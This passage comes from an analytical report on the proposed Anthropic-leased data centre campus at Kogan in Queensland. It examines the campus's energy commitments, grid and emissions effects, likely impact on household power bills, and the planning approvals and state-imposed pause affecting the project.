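None of the four promises requires the new power to be renewable. A new gas plant would count as net-new generation.

The evidence that the pledge covers Australia is one sentence in a brief that officials at the Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote for ministers in April: "Anthropic extends this commitment to Australia." The officials summarised the commitment as paying "its share" of transmission and generation costs, which is weaker than paying for all the upgrades. The MOU does not include the commitment.

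Even if the pledge applies in Australia, its strength depends on the type of deal. Anthropic makes the commitments "directly" where it works with partners to develop data centres for its own use. Where it leases space in existing data centres, it is only "exploring further ways" to deal with its effect on prices. The Western Downs project is a lease, but the building does not exist yet and would probably go ahead only with a tenant like Anthropic. The project therefore looks closer to the first kind of deal, though Anthropic has not publicly confirmed that it agrees.

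### What Zerra DC has offered

Under the reported terms of the lease, Zerra DC would sign power purchase agreements for renewable electricity, which are long-term contracts to buy a plant's output, usually at an agreed price. It would also pay for the grid connection and, according to 李 and ServerNews, would not pass that cost on to existing customers. Anthropic did not confirm this account on the record.

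Zerra DC had already said publicly that it would connect directly to the Braemar substation, pay for the dedicated equipment, and supply the campus in a way that "avoids adverse impacts on consumer power prices". This would include supporting "new renewable generation and firming capacity in Queensland as the project grows" (quoted in AltEnergy, *Three data centre projects in three states, with three differing power plans*, 2026).

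AltEnergy concludes from the last phrase that the campus would at first draw on the grid without supporting any new renewables. That is the most likely reading, but the phrase could also mean that Zerra DC would sign a new contract for each building as it was built. The company has not given an amount or a date in either case.

| Promise | Who would carry it out | Where it comes from | Contract announced |
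|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for the dedicated connection | Zerra DC | Its own statement and Reuters' sources | No |
| Buy renewable power | Zerra DC | Reuters' sources | No |
| Support new renewables and firming | Zerra DC | Its own statement | No |
| Cover the effect on electricity prices | Anthropic | The US pledge, which officials say extends to Australia | No |
| Invest in Australian energy | Anthropic | Its April announcement that it was "exploring" this | No |

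Firmus, the company behind Project Southgate, has made a more definite commitment than Zerra DC. According to AltEnergy, Firmus signed a 12-year agreement in June with the energy trader Gunvor for 600 MW of firm electricity, mainly for a planned expansion in South Australia. The agreement supports a named 200 MW battery. Outsiders can check whether that battery gets built, but they can't check Zerra DC's statement in the same way.

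Information Age reported in August that Anthropic was advertising in Sydney for an energy lead to "secure power capacity and accelerate energy delivery" across the region. The job suggests that Anthropic expects to make some of its own energy deals, perhaps for later sites. It has not announced any energy investment in Australia, although Ayres claimed in April that the partnership was securing one.

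### Four ways to claim renewable power

If Zerra DC signs renewable contracts, their effect will depend on the type of contract. A data centre can call its electricity renewable on at least four grounds.

| Basis of the claim | Effect on emissions | Effect on other customers' prices |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly certificates from existing plants | Almost none, because the plants would have run anyway | Upward, because demand grows and supply does not |
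| Power purchase agreement with an existing plant | Almost none, because other customers lose that plant's power and use more coal and gas | Upward, though the data centre gets a predictable price |
| Additional renewables, matched over a year | A real reduction, but coal and gas plants still run for the data centre at some hours | Downward when the new plants are running, upward when they are not |
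| Additional renewables and storage, matched hour by hour | The largest reduction | The smallest upward pressure, at the highest cost to the buyer |

The first Western Downs building shows the difference between the last two rows. At full load it would draw about 490 MW around the clock, including cooling. To match that over a year with solar power alone, Zerra DC would need contracts for nearly 2 GW of solar farms. At noon on a clear day, the farms would generate up to four times what the building used. The surplus would go to the grid when Queensland's rooftop panels already produce a lot of power, so some of it would displace other solar farms rather than coal. After sunset the building would draw power from the grid, mostly from coal and gas, even though the contracted solar output would equal its consumption over the year.

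The certificate scheme that the AEMC proposed in July falls in between. It has a separate requirement for firm capacity, which a battery or a gas plant could meet, so it would protect the evening supply without requiring it to be clean. Its Renewable Electricity Guarantee of Origin (REGO) certificates record when a plant generated the electricity, which would make hourly matching possible later if governments wanted it.

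### How much wind and solar the campus would need

At full load the four buildings would use about 17.2 TWh a year, so the amounts below are upper limits.

Wind and solar farms rarely run at full power. A farm's capacity factor is its actual output over a year divided by what it would produce at full power all year. At a capacity factor of 35%, a reasonable figure for a good Australian wind farm, 1 GW of wind generates about 3.07 TWh a year (1 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.35), so the campus would need 5.6 GW using only wind. At 25%, 1 GW of solar generates 2.19 TWh a year, so the campus would need nearly 7.9 GW using only solar. If each supplied half the energy, the campus would need 2.8 GW of wind and 3.9 GW of solar.

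The Western Downs Green Power Hub, near Chinchilla in the same region, has a capacity of 400 MW. The Queensland Government's *Renewable energy in Darling Downs South West* describes it as the largest solar farm in Australia. The full campus would need about twenty solar farms of that size, and the first building alone would need about five. Solar farms typically take around two hectares per megawatt, so Zerra DC's entire 725-hectare property would not have room for even one.

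Construction of the Green Power Hub began in June 2020. According to Wikwiand's *Western Downs Green Power Hub*, it was exporting power by August 2022, and workers installed the last panel in May 2023. At the same pace, a solar farm started in January 2027 would first supply the grid in early 2029 and be finished at the end of that year. This excludes the time needed beforehand for land, permits and finance. If the first building opened close to its 2027 target, new plants could supply it from the start only if they were already under construction, which would make it harder to argue that they depended on Zerra DC's money.

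Under AEMC's advice, a data centre could cover this gap by temporarily using existing renewables, then make up the shortfall by surrendering extra certificates in later years. If the first building ran at full load for two years before its wind farms were ready, it would owe certificates for about 8.6 TWh. Making these up over ten years would take an extra 0.86 TWh a year, so Zerra DC would need about 1.7 GW of wind instead of the 1.4 GW that matched the building's own use. The certificates would balance after twelve years, but the building might still have added to total emissions. Coal plants are due to close as the grid gets cleaner, so a megawatt-hour of wind in the late 2030s will probably avoid less coal burning than a megawatt-hour of the building's demand caused in the 2020s.

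On solar power alone, the whole campus would also need about 27 GWh of storage to run through 14 hours without sun. That is about nine times the 3,074 MWh that Supernode, one of Australia's largest battery projects, will store when complete, according to its owner, Quinbrook. Wind power would reduce the storage needed, because wind also blows at night, but a few calm winter days in a row would empty any battery now planned. Batteries are quick to build, though. The second stage of the battery beside the Green Power Hub took 13 months, about a third of the time the solar farm took.

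On 26 August, the day of the National Cabinet meeting, Queensland's parliament passed the bill that created State Strategic Projects. McCredie and Meurling (2026), in *Queensland strategic projects Bill passes, excludes renewables and data centres*, explain that late amendments bar certain solar, wind, battery and data centre developments from that status. The amendments closed the faster route that Gadens had identified in the draft bill, both for data centres and for the plants that might supply them.

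### The grid at Braemar

Coal is still the largest source of electricity in Queensland. Solar meets much of the demand in the middle of the day, while gas plants run mostly in the evening, when people come home and the sun has set. The state government owns most of the coal plants, including Kogan Creek, which is near the site.

That ownership may become important because Bowen would let state-owned fossil fuel generators apply to be a data centre's main source of electricity, as well as allowing gas as a backup for renewables, according to *Data Centre Renewable Rules Face Fresh State-Federal Clash* (Lau, 2026). Kogan Creek would seem eligible to apply. With a capacity of about 750 MW, it could comfortably run the first building but would cover less than 40% of the full campus. It already sells its power, so if Zerra DC bought the output, current customers would need to buy electricity elsewhere,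 and the state's total emissions would rise by about as much as if the campus had bought from the grid.

To connect at Braemar, Zerra DC has to complete Powerlink's connection process. A developer first asks Powerlink about spare capacity, then submits detailed computer models of how its site will behave electrically. Powerlink and AEMO test the models, the parties negotiate a connection agreement, and construction can then begin. The finished site takes power in steps while engineers check that it behaves as modelled.

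The short distance to the substation makes the dedicated connection fairly cheap for a project of this size, but it does not show that the wider network can deliver up to 2.16 GW there when a line or a large generator is out of service. The location may help, because power now flows from the Braemar area towards Brisbane, and a customer there would use some of it before it reached the long lines. Brisbane would then need more power from elsewhere.

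Another worry is that large data centres could disconnect from the grid suddenly. When the voltage dips briefly, for instance after a lightning strike, a data centre may switch to its batteries to protect the computers. If 1.4 GW of computers did that within a second, power stations would suddenly be generating far more than customers were using, and the disturbance could spread. AEMC has been revising the technical standards for large electronic loads for reasons like this and was due to publish its final decision in late October. AEMO has also asked for a rule that would help it monitor such sites better in real time.

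### On-site gas

Howland (2026), in *State tells council to pause decision on Western Downs Digital Park*, reports that Zerra DC has not ruled out building dedicated gas generation on the site. The company has not proposed any, and its planning application would probably need changes to cover a large power station. Still, the option is realistic because the area already has gas fields and gas-fired power stations. Another Australian developer, Beetaloo Energy, is planning up to 2 GW of on-site gas generation for a data centre in the Northern Territory.

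How well gas would fit the promises would depend on how much of it Zerra DC burned. As a backup for wind and solar, it would be compatible with nearly all of them, including the federal policy as Bowen describes it. As the main supply, it would conflict with the renewable contracts that Reuters' sources described and with the federal expectations that Anthropic promised to follow, which include new clean generation or storage. A gas-fired campus could still meet the American pledge in full, since it would bring its own new power and put no extra demand on the grid.

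Other customers could instead pay for it through higher gas prices. An efficient gas plant needs about 7 gigajoules of gas per megawatt-hour, so the full campus would burn around 120 petajoules a year, roughly a quarter of the gas that homes, factories and power stations in eastern Australia now use. Much of Queensland's gas is exported, and some of it might be diverted, but a new buyer of that size would very likely raise gas prices. That could raise electricity prices too, because gas plants often set them in the evening.

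### Estimates of the emissions

The Climate Council, which campaigns for action on climate change, has made the strongest criticism of the project's emissions. Howland reports that the council ranked the Western Downs project as the most polluting data centre proposal in the country. In September it estimated that the campus would add 6.6 million tonnes of climate pollution a year and use three times as much power as Brisbane's 1.4 million residents, according to an AAP report in The Queenslander. AAP does not explain how the council calculated these figures.

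Generating electricity in Queensland emits about 0.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour on average, so the Climate Council's total of 6.6 million tonnes corresponds to about 9.4 TWh a year, a little over half the campus's maximum use. The comparison with Brisbane gives a similar figure. At 5,024 kWh per home and 2.6 people in each, the city's residents would use about 2.7 TWh a year, and three times that is 8.1 TWh. The Climate Council therefore seems to have assumed that the campus would run well below full load on today's grid, although a higher load on a cleaner future grid could produce the same emissions.

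| Supply for the full campus at 17.2 TWh a year | Tonnes of CO₂ per MWh | Million tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Queensland grid at today's average | 0.7 | 12 |
| Simple gas turbines on site | 0.55 | 9.5 |
| Efficient combined-cycle gas plant on site | 0.4 | 6.9 |
| Additional renewables matched hour by hour | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |

An emissions estimate of 6.6 million tonnes is not extreme for a campus that runs on grid power, but it would be far too high if Zerra DC paid for enough new wind, solar and storage. The ranking is less informative than the estimate because, if the Climate Council ranked proposals by total emissions, the largest one in a state that relies on coal would come at or near the top however efficient its buildings were. The 288 MW data centre that Firmus plans at Bell Bay in Tasmania would emit much less per megawatt-hour, mainly because Tasmania has so much hydroelectric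 power.

In the reported parts of their joint statement after the November pause, Anthropic and the project team did not respond to the Climate Council's figures. Queensland has defended its right to use coal and gas. Premier David Crisafulli told the state parliament in August, "We should choose the energy mix, not a minister in Canberra", Information Age reports. The state's energy minister, David Janetzki, was more cautious in May, when he told The National Account that Queensland expected more detail before committing to a national proposal.

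### A test of the federal requirement

Analysts cited in *Bowen test* (Hannam, 2026) warned that the project could add significantly to emissions unless governments made it bring its own renewables, and they saw it as a test of whether the federal government would insist. It is a good test because the project is so large, its tenant publicly supports the federal expectations, and its state has resisted the rule most firmly.

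The federal government also has less power here than its announcements imply. MinterEllison notes that the eastern electricity market operates under a uniform law adopted jointly by the participating states and the Australian Capital Territory, and that the Commonwealth does not have primary authority over it. The firm also quotes wording under which a requirement would apply "unless the jurisdiction opts out". George (2026), in *Six weeks after Albanese pledged renewable-powered data centres*, reports that Queensland and the Northern Territory left the August meeting with the final say over how data centres get their power. That is hard to reconcile with Bowen's insistence that the standards apply without exception, and the bill due in early 2027 will have to resolve the conflict.

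If Queensland gets the final say, the companies' own promises would matter much more, because no law would require Zerra DC to contract for any new wind farms. Anthropic, as a tenant, could still require Zerra DC to do so. The lease may already include that requirement, but its terms are confidential.

### What could happen to household bills

A household's electricity bill covers the costs of generation, the high-voltage transmission network, local distribution lines and the retailer. A large data centre can raise or lower the generation and transmission costs.

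Connection is the simplest cost to assign. The switching stations and short lines that serve only the campus have one user, and Zerra DC has said it will pay for them. Households should not bear any of this cost unless Powerlink finances some of the equipment and the campus then closes early.

**Shared network upgrades.** If more demand at Braemar required Powerlink to strengthen lines hundreds of kilometres away, other customers would use those lines too. Mallesons' *AI data centres in Australia* notes that such costs are not simple to allocate to particular projects. The firm suggests that data centres could pay an extra charge for using upgraded parts of the network, or that governments could create special zones with capacity ready for them. Bowen's two proposed rule changes address this problem. Anthropic's promise to pay for upgrades "needed to interconnect" its data centres might or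 might not cover a distant line that other customers also used.

Rules in the United States leave open who pays for grid upgrades that serve data centres. As a result, customers in seven states of PJM, a large regional grid in the east of the country, are paying for US$4.4 billion of transmission upgrades that served data centres between 2022 and 2024, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*.

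Data centres can also make the network cheaper for households because, as Allens argues, they spread the cost of the grid over more users. Suppose a transmission network costs A$1 billion a year and its customers use 50 TWh a year, so they pay 2 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a campus used another 17.2 TWh, paid the same rate and needed no upgrades, the charge would fall to about 1.5 cents. A home using 5,024 kWh a year would save about A$26. But if upgrades for the campus added more than A$344 million a year to the network's costs, the saving would disappear. The campus would not lower what households pay for local distribution lines, which are a much larger part of most bills, because it would connect directly to the high-voltage network and would not pay for those lines.

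Higher wholesale prices are probably the largest risk. AEMO calls on the cheapest available plants first, and the last plant needed sets the price for all of them. For example, if the last plant needed one evening offered power at A$100 per megawatt-hour, another 490 MW of demand might bring in a gas plant at A$180. Every buyer in Queensland's wholesale market would then face the higher price for that interval. Retailers buy most of their power under contracts, so a lasting increase would reach household bills gradually.

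If the average wholesale price rose by only 1 cent per kilowatt-hour and the retailer passed it on, the same home would pay about A$50 more a year, roughly twice the transmission saving in the example above. Across 50 TWh of other customers' use, the increase would total A$500 million a year. If Anthropic's pledge applied in Queensland, the company would owe about that much each year until enough new generation was running. It has not published a way to calculate the amount or pay it.

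The Greens' *PM's data centre capitulation will push Queensland power bills up* (2026) estimates that Queensland power prices would rise 13% if the federal government allows data centres to run on coal and gas. That estimate covers all data centres, not just this one. It also appears to be a rise in wholesale prices, like the Clean Energy Finance Corporation's forecasts for New South Wales and Victoria. Wholesale energy makes up a little more than a third of a typical household bill, so a 13% rise in the wholesale price would add about 5% to the bill, which would still be unpopular but is much less than the headline suggests.

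Flexible demand would reduce the risk. If the first building cut its use by 200 MW for two hours on the evenings when supply is tightest, AEMO might not have to call on the most expensive gas plants. Anthropic promises this kind of curtailment in the United States. It may be harder at Kogan, because the campus would mainly process users' requests, and Anthropic can't postpone those overnight as it could some training work. Anthropic would have to send them to data centres elsewhere.

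Crisafulli rejects the claim that data centres will raise prices. He told a television interviewer that Queensland's approach "enables us to bring on more power", according to Kyabram Free Press' *Premier plays down data centre impact on power prices*. He would be right if the campus paid for more generation than it used and the new plants ran when power was scarce. Existing coal and gas plants would not have the same effect, because they already supply the market. According to Voltgrid News' *Anthropic Queensland Data Centre* (2026), Deputy Premier Jarrod Bleijie said when he paused the planning decision in November that the government was ensuring that data centres help lower power prices. The companies have promised less, since Zerra DC has committed only to avoiding an increase and Anthropic to covering one.

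## Approvals, local opposition and the pause by Queensland

Zerra DC needs planning permission before it can start building at Kogan, and as of early December 2026 nobody has granted or refused it. A council, a federal agency and a state minister have each dealt with the project.

| | Decision-maker | What it has to judge | Dates in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development application | Western Downs Regional Council | Whether the project suits the site under the council's planning scheme, plus any other relevant matter | Received 16 August, submissions closed 11 November | No decision |
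| Federal environmental check | National Environmental Protection Agency | Whether the project is likely to do significant harm to nationally protected species and places | Referred 28 September, decided 25 November | No further federal assessment needed |
| State direction | Deputy Premier Jarrod Bleijie, who is also planning minister | How the project affects the "state interest" | Published 27 November | Council may not decide for 60 business days |

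The foreign investment review of Anthropic's lease is separate, and the government does not normally publish the advice it receives on such deals.

### The application to the council

Zerra DC's project company asked the council for a "material change of use", the Queensland term for starting a new kind of activity on land. According to w.media, the application covers research and technology industry, workforce accommodation, and a concrete batching plant, which counts as high-impact industry. The data centres come under research and technology industry.

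The project has to go through impact assessment, the more demanding of the two routes. The industrial zoning at Kogan favours Zerra DC, but it does little to help the council judge whether the district can cope with 1.44 GW of computers. Gadens warns that without rules written for data centres, a court may find that the decision-maker applied the wrong criteria. That risk applies to a refusal as well as an approval, because Zerra DC could use the same argument to challenge a refusal.

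The mayor, Andrew Smith, said the council had no deadline, according to Sean. The council had held the application for just over three months when the state stepped in.

### A federal finding that many took for an approval

The federal government's decision on the project was narrower than the environmental approval that several news reports described in late November. Under the EPBC Act, a developer whose project might harm a protected species or place refers it to the federal regulator. The regulator first decides whether the project is a "controlled action", meaning one likely to have a significant impact on something the Act protects. Only controlled actions need a full assessment and then federal approval.

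On 25 November the National Environmental Protection Agency decided that the Western Downs project, referral number 2026/10667, was not a controlled action. It found the project "unlikely to have a significant impact on matters of national environmental significance", as quoted by Howland. Zerra DC therefore did not need federal environmental approval for the project.

A list of decisions from May 2026 on the Federal Register of Legislation (2026) shows projects "not requiring approval", under section 75 of the Act, separately from approvals under section 133. An approval can come with conditions, for example on clearing land or monitoring wildlife. A plain finding that a project is not a controlled action has none, so the federal government would have no environmental conditions to enforce at Kogan.

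The Act protects internationally important wetlands, threatened species and migratory species, among other things. It has no trigger for greenhouse gas emissions or electricity demand, and its water trigger applies to coal mines and gas extraction. The agency could therefore find that a data centre on an old feedlot was unlikely to harm any protected species, even if the campus would add millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The finding applies to the four-building project that Zerra DC referred, so two more buildings or a gas-fired power station would probably need a new referral.

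Greenpeace Australia Pacific called the decision "frankly absurd". Its head of climate and energy, Joe Rafalowicz, said the agency had waved through the most polluting AI data centre proposal in the country. The agency had no power to refuse the project over its emissions, so his criticism applies to the law. He is right that no federal body has yet judged the campus on its emissions or its demand for power.

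The other complaint was that the agency took only two months. Howland's report includes no official reply to it. Two months is about twice the 20 business days that the EPBC Act has long allowed for this first decision, but officials can pause that period to ask for more information, and many decisions take longer. The May list includes a battery project in Victoria and a housing estate in Perth that got the same finding. Both had 2025 referral numbers, so they had waited at least four months.

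The 500 MW Tuckeroo Battery at Hopeland, in the same part of Queensland, went through the same process, also with a 2025 referral. *Notification of referral decision* (2026), from the federal environment department (DCCEEW), records that the battery was not a controlled action either. The department dealt with Australia's largest proposed data centre fairly fast compared with these projects. The priority that the March expectations offer data centres may have helped.

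### The submissions

The best evidence of public opinion comes from the developer, Zerra DC, whose representatives filed a response to the public submissions in November. *Anthropic’s Australian data centre overwhelmingly opposed by residents* (Reuters, 2026) reports their count of 598 submissions. Two supported the project, one was neutral, and 595 opposed it or asked for a delay until the developers had cleared certain environmental hurdles.

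A week later Howland said, without giving a source, that 625 of 627 submissions objected or sought delays. That total was 29 higher than in the first count, perhaps because the council was still registering submissions after the closing date. The first count may also have left out submissions that were not "properly made". In Queensland, a properly made submission arrives on time and includes a name, an address and reasons. Extra submissions can't explain the whole difference, because the number that did not object fell from three to two. Somebody must have classified at least one differently. In both counts, more than 99% of submissions objected or sought delays.

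The objectors worried mainly about how much water and power the campus would use, and whether it would make electricity more expensive. They also expected noise, trucks wearing out local roads during construction, and more competition for homes. Zerra DC's representatives wrote in the filing that many submissions raised "reasonable matters". A spokesperson later told Reuters that the submissions "reinforce that people want a greater say in how the project develops", and that the company was expanding its community engagement and would report on the changes people had asked for. Anthropic declined to comment.

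These numbers are weaker evidence about local opinion than the headline suggests. Only about a third of the submissions came from people living within 200 km of the site, an area that includes Toowoomba but not Brisbane. That is around 200 submissions from the wider region, and the number from Kogan and Dalby is unknown. People who mildly support a project also seldom write to the council. A petition against the data centre has gathered almost 25,000 signatures since August, according to AAP. Many of them must come from elsewhere, because the whole Western Downs council area has only about 35,000 residents, including children.

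The timing suggests that Anthropic's name increased the number of objections. Reuters found in a public log that the application attracted only five in the month before Anthropic was named as the tenant in mid-September. All the others arrived between then and 11 November. The lease turned an obscure application into national news, and many people would have first heard of it then. However, applicants in Queensland normally advertise for submissions some weeks after lodging, so objections would have increased over this period whoever the tenant was.

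Local opponents have mostly asked for a delay. Angela Prenzler, spokesperson for their main group, Western Downs Says Pause, told AAP there was "no current specific legislation at any level of government" to prevent or reduce the project's impacts. General planning and environmental laws apply, but she is right that neither Queensland nor the federal government has yet passed a law written for data centres.

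Greenpeace responded to the federal finding by calling for a moratorium on approving and building AI data centres until there is national legislation. Councils elsewhere had already urged governments to halt developments until the national standards were ready, according to Information Age's *Councils push for data centre pause amid 'significant concerns'* (2026).

### The case for the campus

The project's most powerful supporters are in government. When the lease became public, The Queenslander described both the state government and the regional council as wanting to go "full steam ahead". Premier David Crisafulli had been trying to attract data centres for some time. The New Daily reported that in August, while fighting the federal renewables requirement, he launched his own bid for more data centre investment.

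Supporters point to jobs and the future of the district. Zerra DC and Anthropic made the same case in their joint statement on the pause, promising "skilled, long-term careers for the next generation close to home". They also called the Western Downs one of the best places in Australia to build AI infrastructure, which is easier to defend, given the industrial zone and the substation next door. The forecast of 1,400 permanent workers is doubtful because it doesn't fit the developer's own traffic estimates.

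The Business Council of Australia, which represents large companies, argues in AAP's *Don't scare off data centre investment* (2026) that data centre developers already engage effectively with local communities. That is hard to reconcile with Zerra DC's response to the submissions, in which the company accepted that people wanted more say and promised to do more.

The council is in an awkward position because it publicly welcomed a project that it then has to judge. The mayor has been careful about this. On 1 December he backed the state's pause, saying the community deserved confidence that "the right questions have been asked" before anyone made a decision.

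### Bleijie's direction

Bleijie published his direction in an extraordinary issue of the Queensland Government Gazette on 27 November, two days after the federal finding. He told the council not to decide the application for 60 business days, so the state could further assess the project's economic and environmental impact against the "state interest". He cited the project's potential social, economic and environmental effects, including on electricity supply and water security.

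According to AAP, the direction also describes the campus as "a complex and significant project". Constantin attributes the phrase to a joint statement by Anthropic and the project. Both may be right, since the companies welcomed the direction and could have borrowed its wording.

The legal basis is almost certainly section 95 of Queensland's Planning Act 2016, which lets the planning minister tell a decision-maker what to do with a current application. Bleijie used the same power in his *Direction to Chief Executive of the Planning Act 2016*, published in January 2025, to tell the head of the state's planning department not to decide certain applications for four months. There were three, according to the Queensland Government's *Report to the Legislative Assembly*. He noted that he might call them in or give a further direction during that time.

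This kind of direction only postpones the council's decision. *An alternative way to challenge development*, a fact sheet from the Environmental Defenders Office, explains that after a call-in, the minister would assess the application in the council's place. Howland reports that the state is considering a call-in for the Western Downs project. The wording of the direction also suggests this, because a minister can call in an application only if it involves a state interest. The Planning Act defines a state interest largely as an economic or environmental interest of the state or part of it.

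A call-in has two steps, and Bleijie has already taken both for another energy project near Dalby, a wind farm at Kumbarilla. He first issued the Queensland Government's *Proposed call in notice Marmadua Energy Park*, which gave his reasons, and then took over the application with the government's *Call in notice for a development application under the Planning Act 2016*. By early December he had not announced either step for the data centre.

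The pause could end up hurting opponents who welcomed it, because they can appeal to the Planning and Environment Court, where a judge would consider the merits afresh, only if the council makes the decision. A call-in removes that right, as Sunshine Coast News reported when Bleijie called in a tourist park north of Brisbane, and would leave objectors only judicial review. This might also help explain why Zerra DC and Anthropic welcomed a delay to their project. Because there are nearly 600 potential appellants, the companies may prefer a slower decision that nobody can appeal over a quick one from the council.

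### When the pause ends

The pause will last considerably longer than the "60-day freeze" or "two-month stay" that AAP describes, because it is counted in business days. Sixty business days from 27 November would end on 25 February 2027 if only weekends and public holidays were excluded, but the Planning Act also excludes 20 December to 5 January. The sixtieth business day is therefore 10 March 2027, and the council could decide on 11 March at the earliest.

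Bleijie can bring the date forward with a further direction. In 2025 he released the paused application for the Bungaban wind farm about seven weeks into its four-month pause. His *Notice advising of direction* (2025) ordered a decision within 20 business days and restarted the rest of the process. A month later he ordered a decision on a wind farm within 26 business days, according to the Queensland Government's *Minister's directions and notices*. A pause can therefore end without a call-in. If he waited until 10 March and then gave the Western Downs council 20 business days, it would have to decide by about 9 April.

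Under section 97 of the Planning Act, the minister must also report to parliament on a direction within 14 sitting days, setting out what he considered. Queensland's parliament usually sits for three days in a sitting week and takes a long summer break, so the report could well be tabled after the pause is over.

### The rules Queensland is drafting

The pause also gives the state time to finish a planning framework for data centres. According to Constantin, who cites Reuters, the framework will set out how to weigh what they would do to the power supply, water and nearby communities. Under other rules, which are nearly final, the state would take over from councils the job of approving data centres, and developers would have to show that they had community support.

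The government had signalled this in August, when it barred data centres from becoming State Strategic Projects. The ban covers data centres run for research and development or commercial purposes, and the government can add other purposes by regulation. McCredie and Meurling report that Bleijie told parliament the ban would apply "whilst the government develops the right settings" under the Planning Act, as it had done for renewable energy.

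His comparison with renewable energy is the best clue to what the new rules might contain. In December 2025 the state took over the assessment of large batteries from councils (Queensland Government, 2025). A state agency now assesses each battery against a special code with benchmarks for safety, bushfire risk, noise and effects on farmland. Several councils had asked for batteries to come under the state's reforms. Bleijie said the government was giving local communities "a voice", although their councils no longer make the decision.

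Queensland already has something close to a test of community support for wind farms and large solar farms. Since 2025, developers have had to study a project's social effects and sign a community benefit agreement with the local council before applying for permission. If the state copied this for data centres, Zerra DC would need an agreement with a council that has been favourable to it from the start. Zerra DC could meet that requirement without winning over the people who wrote the submissions. A test based on residents' opinions would be far harder to pass, and it is unclear from the reported outline which kind the state intends.

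It is also unclear whether the new rules would apply to an application that Zerra DC lodged in August. Queensland decision-makers normally judge an application by the rules in force when the developer made it, though they may give weight to later rules, and Parliament can legislate for a different approach. The pause suggests that the government wants the new framework to affect this decision, since waiting for it would otherwise serve little purpose.

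In his statement on the pause, Bleijie asked for data centres that bring lower power prices, investment and jobs, stay out of "people's backyards", and protect the state's water and data sovereignty. The campus should meet the condition about backyards, since it would be in an industrial zone well away from Dalby.

### What is left of the 2027 opening

The project team estimates that the whole campus will take four to six years to build, which works out at 12 to 18 months for each building. If the council approved the project in early April 2027, objectors would have 20 business days to appeal, and the approval would generally not take effect until that period ended. Construction could then start in mid-May, and the first building would be ready between May and November 2028.

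An appeal could add a year or more. A call-in would avoid that, but the minister would first have to publish his intention, take comments and assess the application himself. Even if he approved the campus on the last day of the pause, a building that took 12 months to construct would not open before March 2028. Opening in 2027 would now require either an early end to the pause and very fast construction, or starting with only a small part of the first building.

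The pause may delay Zerra DC by less than these dates imply if the grid connection was going to take longer than the planning decision anyway. The pause also means the campus will probably still lack planning approval when the federal bill on data centres is due, so it would have to meet the new requirements on power and water if the bill exempts only projects that already have approval.

It is unclear whether Anthropic could leave the lease if the building is late. Tenants that sign before the landlord has planning permission often keep that right, but the terms of this lease are confidential.

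Goodman, a property group, cancelled a A$1.2 billion data centre in Sydney in September after a backlash from residents. At roughly 100 MW, that project was much smaller than the one at Kogan. Clark and Kaye (2026), in *Exclusive-Australian outback data centre pulls timeline after regulator stalls*, report that NextDC delayed an expansion in Melbourne over energy supply, and that Energy North dropped its June 2028 target for a 1 GW site on a remote Northern Territory cattle station after the regulator suspended its own deadline.
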